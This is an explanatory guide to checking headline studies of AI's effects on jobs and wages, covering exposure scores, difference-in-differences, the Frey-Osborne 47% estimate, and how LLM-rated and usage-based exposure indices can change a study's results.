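# How to check a headline study of AI's effects on jobs and wages

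## What studies of AI and jobs measure

Most current research on AI and jobs dates from after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and made generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request) widely available. Economists are studying whether the technology is changing how many people have work, whom employers hire, how many hours people work and what they earn. They use payroll records, tax records, surveys and experiments, and their results seem to contradict each other.

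Two of the best-known results show the problem. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), a Stanford payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI is 19% lower than it would be had it kept pace with less exposed occupations, and that the gap is widening. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), a Danish adoption study by Humlum and Vestergaard, found no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%.

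Both results can be correct, because the researchers compared different groups. The Stanford team compared some occupations with others, whether or not anyone in them used AI. The Danish team compared people and workplaces that use chatbots with those that do not. In the wider literature, some researchers report falling demand for exposed workers, others no effect and others faster growth. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, a study of an AI coding assistant at 5,414 firms, argue that choices about which groups to compare may explain much of this conflict.

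### Tasks, exposure, adoption and outcomes

An occupation is a line of work, such as receptionist, and a task is one of the things people in that occupation do. Equitable Growth's *Navigating the research on the impacts of AI on work* (2026), a guide for general readers, uses receptionists as an example. Grammar software may take over their proofreading and voice-to-text software may speed up their transcription, but neither helps them greet visitors. American researchers usually take their task lists from O*NET, a public database covering about 1,000 occupations.

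Three further terms are easy to confuse. Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it. Adoption is actual use of AI by a worker or a firm. An outcome is what happened to workers' employment, hiring, hours or pay. A receptionist's job may be highly exposed in an office that has never bought any AI software. If the office does buy some, the receptionist may use it every day and still have the same job at the same wage. So neither high exposure nor heavy adoption establishes that any outcome has changed.

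Estimates of AI adoption also depend heavily on what counts as adoption. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, asks whether a firm has adopted AI if its staff used it once, if 1% of them use it, or if they use only the free version. One Census Bureau survey put adoption at close to 10% of US firms, but it covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", and 16% of the firms it approached replied. The payments company Ramp, which counts business subscriptions to AI services, put adoption at about 44%. Ramp's customers may be keener on technology than most firms, but its count misses employees who use a personal chatbot account for work.

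### Five kinds of study

Headline studies fall into five kinds: exposure indices, comparisons between occupations, comparisons between users and non-users, experiments on tasks, and surveys or employer statements. In each kind, researchers observe different things and need different assumptions to draw conclusions about jobs.

An exposure index scores occupations using descriptions of their tasks. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced the index that other researchers use most. Human raters and the AI model GPT-4 went through the tasks in O*NET and counted a task as exposed if access to a large language model (the technology behind chatbots), or to software built on one, would cut the time it takes by at least half. Each occupation's score combines the ratings of its tasks. The calculation does not track actual workers or employers, so inferring job losses from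 the score requires assuming that firms will adopt AI wherever it is technically possible and will use the time saved to employ fewer people. Eloundou and colleagues assume neither. They offer no timeline for adoption, and their measure does not separate AI that helps a worker from AI that displaces one. *AI and jobs*, a review of the field by Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), objects that such indices leave out the economic, legal and social conditions that determine how fast firms adopt AI. That is a fair criticism of how people use the scores, but the scores are still informative. Chandar points to later research in which they closely matched actual use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

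In comparisons between occupations, researchers rank occupations by exposure to AI and use employment records to track outcomes for the more and less exposed groups. They usually do not observe whether anyone in those occupations used AI. They use the less exposed occupations to estimate what would have happened to workers in the more exposed ones without AI. This works only if AI is the only reason the two groups' outcomes diverged.

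A confounder is something other than AI that is linked to exposure or adoption and also affects the outcome. For example, many of the jobs that score high on exposure are desk jobs that people can do from home. If employers turned against remote work for reasons unrelated to AI, exposed occupations would shrink and AI could be wrongly blamed. A review from Brookings, a Washington think tank, names over-hiring during the pandemic, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers as other possible confounders. Raymond and Dillon estimate that contractions in particular occupations, separate from the adoption of AI, account for at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022. A confounder can also hide an effect. If demand for exposed occupations were booming for other reasons, AI could remove many jobs there without the comparison showing any loss.

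Some studies measure adoption directly by comparing people or firms that use AI with those that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers about their chatbot use and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Researchers who make these comparisons assume that adopters would have fared the same as non-adopters without AI, and there is often reason to doubt this. In Raymond and Dillon's data, the firms that adopted the coding assistant early were already hiring more workers each month before it existed. A researcher who simply compared them with the other firms afterwards would credit the software with growth that had begun without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call comparisons of adopting and non-adopting firms promising, but they warn about poor measures of adoption and about firms that change their plans before they adopt AI.

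Experiments on tasks avoid this problem. Researchers randomly assign who may use the AI tool, so the two groups differ only by chance, and then measure how fast or how well each group does a piece of work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the typical productivity gain at roughly 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments. These are among the most secure causal findings in the field, but they are about tasks, and more than 70% of the experiments in that review used simple, well-defined ones. To draw conclusions about employment, one must assume that the gain isn't lost in the rest of the job and know what the employer does with it. For example, a firm whose staff write reports faster can cut staff or sell more reports.

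Surveys and employer statements record what people believe, or what they are willing to say. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) surveyed workers, who on average saw a 20% chance of losing their own job to generative AI within two years. Such answers are more reliable on what people did, such as whether they used a chatbot last week, than on what would have happened without AI. An executive cannot observe whether the firm would have hired more graduates without AI any better than an economist can. Executives also have a reason to shade their answers, because, as the Brookings review notes, attributing a hiring freeze to AI is more flattering than admitting to having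 hired too many people after the pandemic.

Many papers combine these methods. The Danish adoption study uses a survey to identify who adopted AI, then uses government registers to find out what happened to them. Occupation comparisons take their rankings from exposure indices. A reader only needs to know which of the five methods produced the headline figure.

### Difference-in-differences

Researchers who compare occupations, or AI users with non-users, mostly use difference-in-differences. This method compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a comparison group. The invented figures below show average monthly pay for workers who started using AI after 2022 and for workers who did not.

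| | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI | $4,000 | $4,300 | +$300 |
| Workers who do not | $3,600 | $3,800 | +$200 |

The estimated effect of AI is $300 − $200 = $100 a month.

Two other numbers from the same table would be misleading as estimates of AI's effect. The users earned $500 more than the non-users in 2024, but $400 of that gap existed before any of them used AI. The users' pay rose by $300 after they took up AI, but the non-users' pay also rose by $200. The subtraction removes both the earlier gap and the shared rise. It compares the users' actual pay with a counterfactual, which is an estimate of what they would have earned without AI. The non-users' $200 rise suggests that the users' pay would have gone from $4,000 to $4,200 without AI, and it actually reached $4,300.

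That step contains the assumption on which everything else depends. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, a survey of the method, call it parallel trends: without the treatment, the average outcome in the two groups would have changed by the same amount. If Y(0) stands for the pay that a worker would have had without AI, the assumption is that

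average change in Y(0) among users = average change in Y(0) among non-users.

The groups may start at different pay levels, as they do in the table, but the calculation is only right if their pay would have changed by the same amount without AI. If the users were ambitious people in line for promotion, whose pay would have risen by $300 anyway, the true effect of AI is zero, not $100. If instead they worked in a declining trade and would have gained only $50, AI raised their pay by $250 a month, and the $100 estimate is less than half the true effect.

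Researchers can't check the assumption directly, because nobody can observe what users would have earned in 2024 without AI. They can, however, look at earlier years. If users' pay was already growing faster than non-users' pay between 2018 and 2022, the gap began to widen before AI could have caused it. This earlier divergence is called a pre-trend, and it makes the $100 estimate suspect. Finding no pre-trend is weaker evidence for the assumption than it seems. Roth and colleagues point out that tests often lack the statistical power to detect one, and two groups whose pay moved together until 2022 may still have diverged afterwards for reasons unrelated to AI.

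The "before" figure must also come from a time when AI had not yet affected anyone's behaviour. If an employer stops hiring six months before a planned rollout, its headcount is already lower when the rollout begins, so a comparison that starts then misses part of the drop. The subtraction also cannot detect effects that AI had equally on both groups, because it cancels out any change they share.

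Researchers normally study a sample of workers, so the $100 estimate has a margin of error. A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that the data do not rule out at a stated level, usually 95%. (If researchers drew many samples and built a 95% interval from each in the same way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value.) If the interval ran from −$50 to $250, AI could have lowered pay, had no effect or raised it substantially, and "no significant effect" would mean only that the sample couldn't show which. An interval from −$20 to $20 would rule out a large effect. The Danish result is informative because its interval is narrow. However, the interval accounts only for chance in the data, so a large sample will still produce a narrow interval around the wrong number if the two groups were never on parallel paths.

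A reader can start by checking whether the headline figure is an exposure estimate or a measured outcome, and whether another exposure score would change it. The next checks are whether exposed occupations differed in ways other than AI, whether a gap between groups means that jobs were lost, and whether the AI users resemble the people they are compared with. What the evidence can show also depends on whom the data cover, whether a result about tasks extends to jobs, and whether enough time has passed for an effect to appear. The last checks are who named AI as the cause, which version of the study is circulating, and who supplied the data.

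## Is the figure an exposure estimate or a measured outcome?

News reports present both exposure estimates and measured outcomes as a percentage of jobs or workers. To measure an outcome, researchers need records of employment, hiring, hours or pay from at least two dates, and usually a comparison group. To estimate exposure, they need only a list of tasks and someone to judge what AI could do with each one. So if a study contains no employment or pay records, its headline figure cannot be a count of jobs lost.

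### How researchers build an exposure score

Readers are most likely to see the exposure scores that Eloundou and colleagues released in 2023 and published in *Science* in 2024. The team started with 19,265 tasks from the O*NET database, each belonging to one of 1,016 occupations, and about 2,000 broader work activities that appear in multiple occupations.

The raters judged whether AI could at least halve the time a worker of average expertise would need for a task, at equal quality. "Equal quality" meant that the person receiving the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. The raters classed a task as directly exposed if a chatbot alone could save that much time, as in translating a text. They classed it as exposed through added software if a chatbot alone could not, but they could imagine software built on a language model that would, such as a tool that searches a company's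 own records. They classed all other tasks as unexposed, including those that require a lot of human contact.

The rest is arithmetic. The main score, called beta, is

beta = share of tasks directly exposed + ½ × share exposed through added software.

The half weight reflects the extra investment the software would need. Eloundou and colleagues also report a lower bound, alpha, which leaves out the second group, and an upper bound, zeta, which counts it in full. In many of their calculations, tasks O*NET lists as core to an occupation count twice as much as supplemental ones. The example below scores an invented clerical job that way.

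| Task | Weight | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Draft routine letters | 2 | Directly exposed |
| Summarise very long case files | 2 | Exposed through added software |
| Greet and direct visitors | 2 | Not exposed |
| Translate notices | 1 | Directly exposed |
| Set up the meeting room | 1 | Not exposed |

The weights add up to 8. Alpha is 3/8, or 0.375. Beta is (3 + ½ × 2)/8 = 0.5, and zeta is 5/8, or 0.625.

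The raters judged only whether AI could speed up each task, so that beta of 0.5 doesn't mean AI could do half of the job. A clerk who uses AI to draft letters twice as fast still has to draft them. An occupation would also score 0.5 if every one of its tasks were exposed only through software that nobody had written yet. The weights don't measure time, so a core task that fills most of the day counts the same as one that takes ten minutes. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the relative importance of tasks produces some curious results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

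Using beta, they estimated that around 80% of American workers are in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% are in occupations with at least half exposed. The second figure depends heavily on how added software is counted. On the human ratings, only 3% of workers have more than half of their tasks exposed if the software is left out, but up to 49% have at least half exposed if it counts in full. They also estimated the share of all tasks, rather than workers, that would be affected. People could do about 15% of tasks much faster with a language model alone, and between 47% and 56% with added software.

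Eloundou and colleagues warn that a high exposure score does not necessarily mean AI can fully automate an occupation's tasks. They call their 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary and expected actual time savings to be smaller than their estimates. Their raters knew language models well but mostly did not work in the occupations they were rating. Exposure can also fall far short of replacement. Their instructions, for example, class prescribing allergy medication as exposed through added software but note that a human must still make the final decision.

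### From exposed tasks to jobs

Turning an exposure score into a change in employment takes several more numbers, and the score supplies none of them. Suppose that half of an occupation's work, measured in hours, consists of exposed tasks. Employers adopt AI for 40% of that work, and AI halves the time it takes. The labour needed for each unit of output then falls by

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10%.

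Employment need not fall by 10%, because the employer may now sell more. Assume that labour is the only cost and that competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, so the price also drops to 0.9 of its old level. How much more customers buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If e is constant, sales become 0.9^(−e) times their old level. Employment is the labour per unit multiplied by the number of units, so it becomes

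0.9 × 0.9^(−e) = 0.9^(1−e)

of its old level.

| Elasticity (e) | Change in output | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −10% |
| 0.5 | +5% | −5% |
| 1 | +11% | none |
| 1.5 | +17% | +5% |

The technology and the exposure score are the same in every row, and the only difference is how much more customers buy when prices fall. A company has to file one set of accounts a year no matter how cheap accountants become, but it might order much more custom software if programmers became cheaper.

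The result also depends on how far the price falls. If labour is only half of the firm's costs, the price falls by 5% instead of 10%, and employment drops by about 3% even at an elasticity of 1.5. If the firm keeps the saving as profit, customers have no reason to buy more and employment falls by the full 10%. Losses could also be much larger than any in the table. If employers adopted AI for all the exposed work and it cut the time by 90%, labour per unit would fall by 45%, and at an elasticity of 0.5 about a quarter of jobs would be lost. The calculation leaves out pay, which depends partly on whether AI takes over the expert or the routine parts of a job, as the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson have argued.

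### The 47% estimate

The most famous exposure estimate comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), published nine years before ChatGPT was released. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They counted an occupation as automatable only if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks. Frey and Osborne then trained an algorithm to predict these labels from nine characteristics of the work, such as originality, negotiation and manual dexterity, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. Occupations with a probability above 0.7, which they called "high risk", accounted for 47% of American jobs in 2010.

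They described these jobs as potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and wrote that they were not trying to forecast how the mix of occupations would change. Many readers took the number as a forecast anyway. Coelli and Borland (2019), two economists at the University of Melbourne, traced most of the headlines about nearly half of all jobs disappearing to this study. According to the New Statesman, a leading designer of Finland's 2017–2018 basic income trial also cited it. Sceptics also treated it as a forecast. In *Oops* (2022), the American think tank ITIF described it as an estimate that technology would probably eliminate 47% of US jobs within 20 years, and said the losses had not happened.

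Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, replied that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and did not address the pace of automation. That is mostly fair, but their wording had encouraged people to misread it as a forecast. The 2013 paper suggests treating the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with high-probability occupations "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". Seven years after publication, Frey described it to the New Statesman as the "most methodologically solid prediction out there".

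The number also depends on the threshold for high risk. In *Behind the headline number*, a longer paper from the same year, Coelli and Borland recalculated it with other thresholds. The share of jobs at high risk was 64% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31% with a cut-off of 0.9. They also questioned the original labels. The experts had marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the job includes interviewing staff and interpreting an organisation's performance.

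Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, arrived at a far lower figure. They objected that people with the same job title do different things, and that most occupations include some tasks that machines cannot easily take over. For example, Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but 76% of these clerks did group work or dealt with people face to face. Arntz and colleagues used an international survey of what workers do in their jobs. They estimated how workers' tasks, and traits such as education and income, were related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, then used that relationship to give each worker a new score. Only 9% of American workers scored 70% or more.

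The 9% estimate has its own problems. Osborne and Frey objected to its use of workers' personal traits, since a taxi driver's doctorate doesn't make the job any harder to automate. Coelli and Borland doubt that differences between workers in the same occupation explain much of the gap between the 9% and the 47%. The survey data sorted workers into only 39 broad occupational groups, which hides differences between the occupations in each group. If a group contains two equally large occupations with probabilities of 90% and 30%, and the survey answers don't distinguish between them, every worker in the group gets a score of about 60%. Nobody then passes the 70% line, although half of them would if the occupations were scored separately. The point that few occupations can be fully automated still holds, but the 9% figure is much less secure.

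Arntz and colleagues did not offer their figure as a forecast of job losses either, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers can switch to other tasks, and new technology creates demand for labour elsewhere.

Coelli and Borland later compared Frey and Osborne's scores with employment records in the United States. Between 2013 and 2018, employment grew by about 7.4% in high-risk occupations and about 10.9% in others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When they used the full range of probabilities instead of the single cut-off, growth was clearly slower in occupations with a higher probability of automation. That relationship largely disappeared once they accounted for a standard classification of jobs as routine or non-routine and manual or cognitive.

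The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tested a different set of scores, which had put 14% of jobs at high risk. Its *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) reports that between 2012 and 2019 employment grew by 6% in the riskier half of occupations and by 18% in the safer half. The scores therefore helped identify which occupations would grow more slowly. But most of the riskier occupations still gained workers, so it would have been wrong to read "high risk" as "about to shrink".

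Automation may still have destroyed jobs despite these results. Employment was recovering from the financial crisis in many countries, and a growing occupation may have grown less than it would have without new technology. Both studies also end before ChatGPT, so they test the older scores, not the effects of generative AI. The period of "a decade or two" from 2013 has not ended yet.

### How scores turn into predictions of job losses

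The newer scores are also used well beyond their original purpose. In *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), Lund, Euyang and colleagues at Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company, examine how other writers have used the 2023 ratings. They argue that policy-facing analyses now use the ratings to ask which workers need protection and which regions are at risk, often without mentioning the limitations that Eloundou and colleagues spelled out. One of their examples, a 2026 analysis of career pathways, cites only later works built on the scores, so readers would have to go back through those works to find the original caveats.

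Their evidence is better on how widely the scores have spread than on how often people misuse them. They present a sample of studies, mostly by researchers rather than governments, and don't count how many left out the caveats. Some users were open about the limits. Humlum and Vestergaard, who used the scores to choose which occupations to follow in their Danish adoption study, acknowledged that translating American job categories into international ones had narrowed their choice.

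Leaving out the caveats can cause understatement as well as exaggeration. The 2023 instructions told raters to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words of text and had no information from the past year. Current chatbots read much longer documents and search the web. An analyst who presents the 2023 scores as a description of today's AI will probably understate what it can do. The same analyst may then overstate the consequences by treating exposed jobs as lost jobs, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

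A Microsoft study, *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), had the same kind of reception in the press in the summer of 2025. It analysed 200,000 American conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. Its "AI applicability score" is a form of observed exposure, meaning an exposure measure that also uses records of what people do with an AI system. The researchers used a language model to sort the conversations into 332 kinds of work activity, such as gathering information or explaining a rule. For each activity that made up at least 0.05% of use, they multiplied three numbers: how often Copilot completed the task, how often it could handle at least a moderate share of that kind of work, and how important the activity was to the occupation. An occupation's score is the sum of these products.

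Sales occupations scored 0.32, near the top, and healthcare support scored 0.05, near the bottom, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. A score of 0.32 doesn't mean that AI can do 32% of sales work, or that 32% of sales jobs will disappear. Tomlinson and colleagues advise comparing occupations with each other, because the absolute values depend heavily on the 0.05% threshold. They also didn't know the Copilot users' occupations. Historians score highly because Copilot is good at the kinds of things historians do, regardless of who is asking.

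Kanchwala (2025) noted in *Microsoft Responds to AI Job Loss Report* that many news outlets had instead claimed that AI might eliminate more than 40 occupations. Teachers, telemarketers and journalists headed the list. Fortune offered the ranking as help for workers wondering which careers "might soon disappear".

In a correction, Microsoft's *Applicability vs. job displacement*, the researchers write that the study "does not draw any conclusions about jobs being eliminated" and that the paper had cautioned against using it that way. They add that it is nearly impossible to tell which conversations were for work and which for leisure, and that a job is much more than its list of tasks. Microsoft sells Copilot, so it has a commercial reason to say that AI is useful to workers rather than that it replaces them. But the correction is sound whatever the motive, because the researchers had no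 data on hiring, layoffs or pay. For the same reason, the study is not evidence that these jobs are safe.

### Using scores to decide where to look

Exposure scores can still help researchers and labour ministries decide which of hundreds of occupations to examine first, since employment records arrive late. Lund and colleagues criticise the scores but accept that they can show "where to look". The Stanford payroll study used them this way before turning to employment records.

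Some evidence supports using the rankings this way. The OECD's scores identified occupations that later grew more slowly. Tomlinson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 (1 would be perfect agreement) between the 2023 ratings and their own scores from Copilot use, although the ratings appear to have underestimated the relevance of AI to proofreaders and software developers.

But a ranking is only worth using if it improves on simpler ones, and Frey and Osborne's probabilities did not do so in the American data. Indices also differ in which occupations they rank as most exposed. Lund and colleagues cite research by Sam Manning, who co-developed the 2023 scores, and others, which combined exposure with measures of how well workers could cope with losing a job, including their savings, age and transferable skills. Highly exposed workers tended to be better able than average to cope. A government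 that sent retraining money wherever exposure scores were highest would therefore often help the people best able to manage without it, and could miss the smaller groups who are both exposed and poorly placed to adapt.

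## Would another exposure score give the same answer?

Many researchers rank occupations by the exposure ratings that GPT-4 produced for Eloundou and colleagues in 2023. A different score could group the same occupations differently and change a study's conclusion. In 2026, several teams tested how much the choice of score matters.

### Changing the AI model that does the rating

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave three newer models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5) the 2023 rating instructions and identical tasks. The models' agreement on task ratings was as low as 57%, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 across models. Northwestern University, Yin's employer, reports in *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* that one model rated 3% of occupations as high risk and another rated 51% as high risk.

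The two ranges are easy to confuse. Yin's opinion piece *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026) gives the share of occupations with high exposure as 14% to 51%. But the working paper describes a 3.6-fold spread in average exposure, which is the ratio of 0.51 to 0.14. So the 14% is probably an average exposure score, not a share of jobs at risk.

The work also appeared as a VoxEU column, *When the Ruler Is Made of the Thing It Measures*. The title refers to the team's main objection, that AI is being used to measure its own reach. Some of the spread may still reflect real progress, since newer models' scores may account for abilities that GPT-4 lacked. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that economists are 10% exposed according to GPT-4, just over 50% according to GPT-5 and 80% according to Claude. But Gemini 2.5 is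 also newer than GPT-4, and it gave the lowest estimates. The models seem to interpret the question differently. Claude rates chief executives and factory supervisors as highly exposed on the grounds that AI can manage people, while Gemini rates them very low.

Differences like this can reverse a result. The invented example below has four occupations of equal size, and two models give clerks and managers different exposure scores.

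| Occupation | Change in employment | Exposure, model A | Exposure, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | −6% | High | High |
| Clerks | −2% | High | Low |
| Managers | +8% | Low | High |
| Cleaners | 0% | Low | Low |

With model A's ratings, employment falls by 4% on average in the exposed occupations and rises by 4% in the others, a gap of −8 percentage points. With model B's, employment rises by 1% in the exposed occupations and falls by 1% in the others, a gap of +2 points.

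Yin and colleagues found a milder version of this in real data. When they compared American counties, the estimated effect of exposure on employment ranged from significantly negative to slightly positive, depending on which model's ratings they used. The positive estimate was not distinguishable from zero, so Yin's statement in the opinion piece that one model "predicted employment gains" is too strong. When they compared individual workers, the largest estimate was 2.4 times the smallest.

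The choice of model also matters more when researchers use the scores themselves than when they use only the ranking. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine models rate the tasks in British jobs. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38% across the models, but the rankings were much more alike, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. If one model scores three jobs at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and another gives each job half that score, the number above 0.5 drops from two to none, but the order stays the same.

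Even similar rankings did not always give the same result. Under all nine models, pay in more exposed occupations fell relative to pay in less exposed ones after 2022, although the decline had begun before ChatGPT. Online vacancies also fell under all nine. But once Henseke and colleagues accounted for how easily people could do each job from home, vacancies in exposed occupations rose significantly under seven models and fell slightly under two.

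Yin told her university that the models' rankings barely correlate, which is hard to reconcile with the British figures. One reason may be that Henseke and colleagues rated tasks within 25 broad occupational groups, where agreement is easier than across hundreds of detailed occupations. The instructions also matter. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) uses different instructions, for rating how feasible it would be to train AI on a task by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success). Three models from three companies produced scores with correlations of about 0.97, so different models can apply some instructions consistently. But consistent ratings can still be wrong, because the models may share a bias that comparing them wouldn't reveal.

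### Do the scores measure AI or cognitive work?

In *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, Rai (2026) compared three well-known scores with older measures of what people do at work. The first is the 2023 GPT-4 score. The second, AIOE, dates from 2021 and relies on people's judgements of how closely AI applications relate to human abilities. The third, by the economist Michael Webb, measures how much the text of AI patents overlaps with descriptions of tasks.

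Across 773 occupations, an index of how much cognitive ability a job requires had a correlation of 0.85 with AIOE and 0.70 with the GPT-4 score. Both scores were strongly negatively correlated with manual ability. Occupations that score high on either measure tend to pay more, but among occupations that require similar cognitive ability, Rai found that higher scores went with lower pay. The patent score had a correlation of only 0.13 with cognitive ability, and its links with pay did not reverse in that comparison.

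Language models mostly do cognitive work, so any good measure of exposure to them should be higher for cognitive jobs. A high correlation therefore doesn't make the scores wrong, but it does leave comparisons based on them open to confounders, such as a slump in hiring for desk work. There is evidence that exposed jobs were already in trouble before ChatGPT (*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, 2026).

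Rai recommends that researchers account for cognitive content when they use judgement-based scores. This adjustment is a useful test, but it can hide a real effect. If AI has reduced demand for cognitive work in general, comparing only equally cognitive jobs will leave much of that reduction out of the estimate. The patent score isn't an easy replacement. Webb built it before ChatGPT existed, so it may be unrelated to cognitive work partly because it reflects older kinds of AI. Rai acknowledges that the patent score's validity is untested.

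### Scores that use records of AI use

Other researchers base their scores partly on actual use, as the Microsoft team did with Copilot. In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published its own measure of observed exposure. A task counts if it passes two tests. It must appear at least 100 times in the company's records of work-related use, and the 2023 scores must rate it as something a language model could speed up, alone or with added software. Tasks that Claude carries out automatically get full weight, and tasks in which it assists a person get half. Anthropic then averages the tasks by the share of working time each takes up. If automated tasks take up 40% of a job, assisted tasks 20% and uncounted tasks the rest, its observed exposure is

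0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, or 50%.

Observed exposure is usually far lower than the 2023 scores. In computer and mathematical occupations it was 33%, against 94% on the 2023 measure. Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%, while 30% of American workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero. Using this measure, Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. It did find a barely statistically significant 14% drop in the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations.

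Observed exposure also tracked official forecasts better than the 2023 scores did. The US government's projection of an occupation's growth to 2034 was 0.6 points lower for every 10-point increase in observed exposure. The 2023 scores alone showed no such relationship. This is modest support for observed exposure, since the projections could be wrong.

The new measure depends on the old one, because a task that GPT-4 rated as unexposed in 2023 scores zero on the new measure no matter how often people use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions and AI exposure, concludes that this kind of hybrid score cannot serve as independent evidence of how widely people have adopted AI.

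### Whose conversations are in the data?

Claude's users are not representative of the workforce. Yin and Ogut (2026) report in *Who Uses AI?* that computer and mathematical tasks account for 32% of conversations on Claude's consumer service and 52% of its use by business customers. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of American employment. Food preparation occupations make up 8.8% of employment, but their tasks account for only 0.7% of conversations.

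To see whether this affects results, Yin and Ogut repeated the employment comparison with different sets of conversations. Data from Claude's consumer service suggested that exposure had reduced employment, but data from business customers in the same periods gave a positive estimate that was not distinguishable from zero. The estimated fall in employment was nearly twice as large with the newest consumer data as with the oldest.

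They then adjusted the scores so that each occupation counted in proportion to its number of workers instead of conversations. The estimated effect based on Anthropic's data shrank by 93%, to a level indistinguishable from zero. The effect based on data from Microsoft's Copilot, whose users more closely resemble the workforce, shrank by 42% and remained statistically significant. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers replaced statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries at the top of the exposure ranking.

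The adjusted estimates aren't necessarily more accurate. Programmers appear so often in Claude's records partly because they use AI more than other workers, so an adjustment that removes this difference may also remove part of AI's effect on jobs. Yin and Ogut treat the original and adjusted estimates as two ends of a range. Low use of Claude doesn't show that a job is safe from AI, because its workers may use another company's product or have no access to AI at work.

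Usage-based scores also depend on how each conversation is matched to a task. Anthropic (2026) explains in its January report on economic data that it produced its measures by asking its own model, Claude, questions about transcripts, so Claude's classification mistakes enter the scores. Surveys of workers suggest that such mistakes can be large. Yin and Ogut cite research on ChatGPT in which more than 15% of chats were classed as editing written materials, a task found only in occupations that employ 1.6% of workers. Usage logs also don't show what happens after a conversation ends. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged this gap in its June report and has started surveying users.

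### How the design of an index changes the count

In May 2026 a team at MIT argued that exposure scores should rely on outside evidence that readers can inspect, instead of a model's unaided judgement. Its index followed in November. For *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven freely downloadable models rate 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks. Each model received news and research passages about AI, along with information about working conditions. It had to break the task into steps and base its rating on the step that took up most of the time.

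The team published one version that averages the seven models equally and another that weights them to match Anthropic's usage data more closely. It also varied the credit given to tasks that AI could speed up only with added software or the ability to interpret images. Eloundou and colleagues had set this credit at one half. The table shows how many million American workers are in occupations that score above 0.5.

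| Credit for such tasks | 2023 scores | New index, equal weights | New index, matched to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The same 2023 ratings can give 5.5 million or 74.1 million exposed workers, depending on how much credit the index gives for unrealised potential. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right amount of credit, because it depends on how much of that potential the index is meant to count. The choice also determines whether the count of exposed workers is higher or lower under the new index than under the old one.

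The results also depended heavily on the supporting material given to the models. The version matched to Claude use counted 30.1 million exposed workers at half credit with the news passages, workplace information and step-by-step procedure, and 49.9 million without them. With this material, some occupations' scores differed greatly from their 2023 ratings. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

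Matching the index to Claude use also carried over the bias towards well-paid work. Average exposure fell by about a third among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, from 0.127 with equal weights to 0.086 after matching, but by only about 15% among the highest-paid fifth, from 0.493 to 0.418. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the equally weighted version for describing what AI can do. They had no independent human ratings to check the labels against, and their relatively small models may underestimate what larger ones can do.

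### When several scores agree

Some results hold under different exposure scores. In the Stanford payroll study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that young workers in exposed occupations still fall behind under alternative measures of exposure. The gap is therefore unlikely to come from an oddity in GPT-4's ratings. This agreement is weaker evidence that AI caused the gap, because most exposure scores pick out similar jobs.

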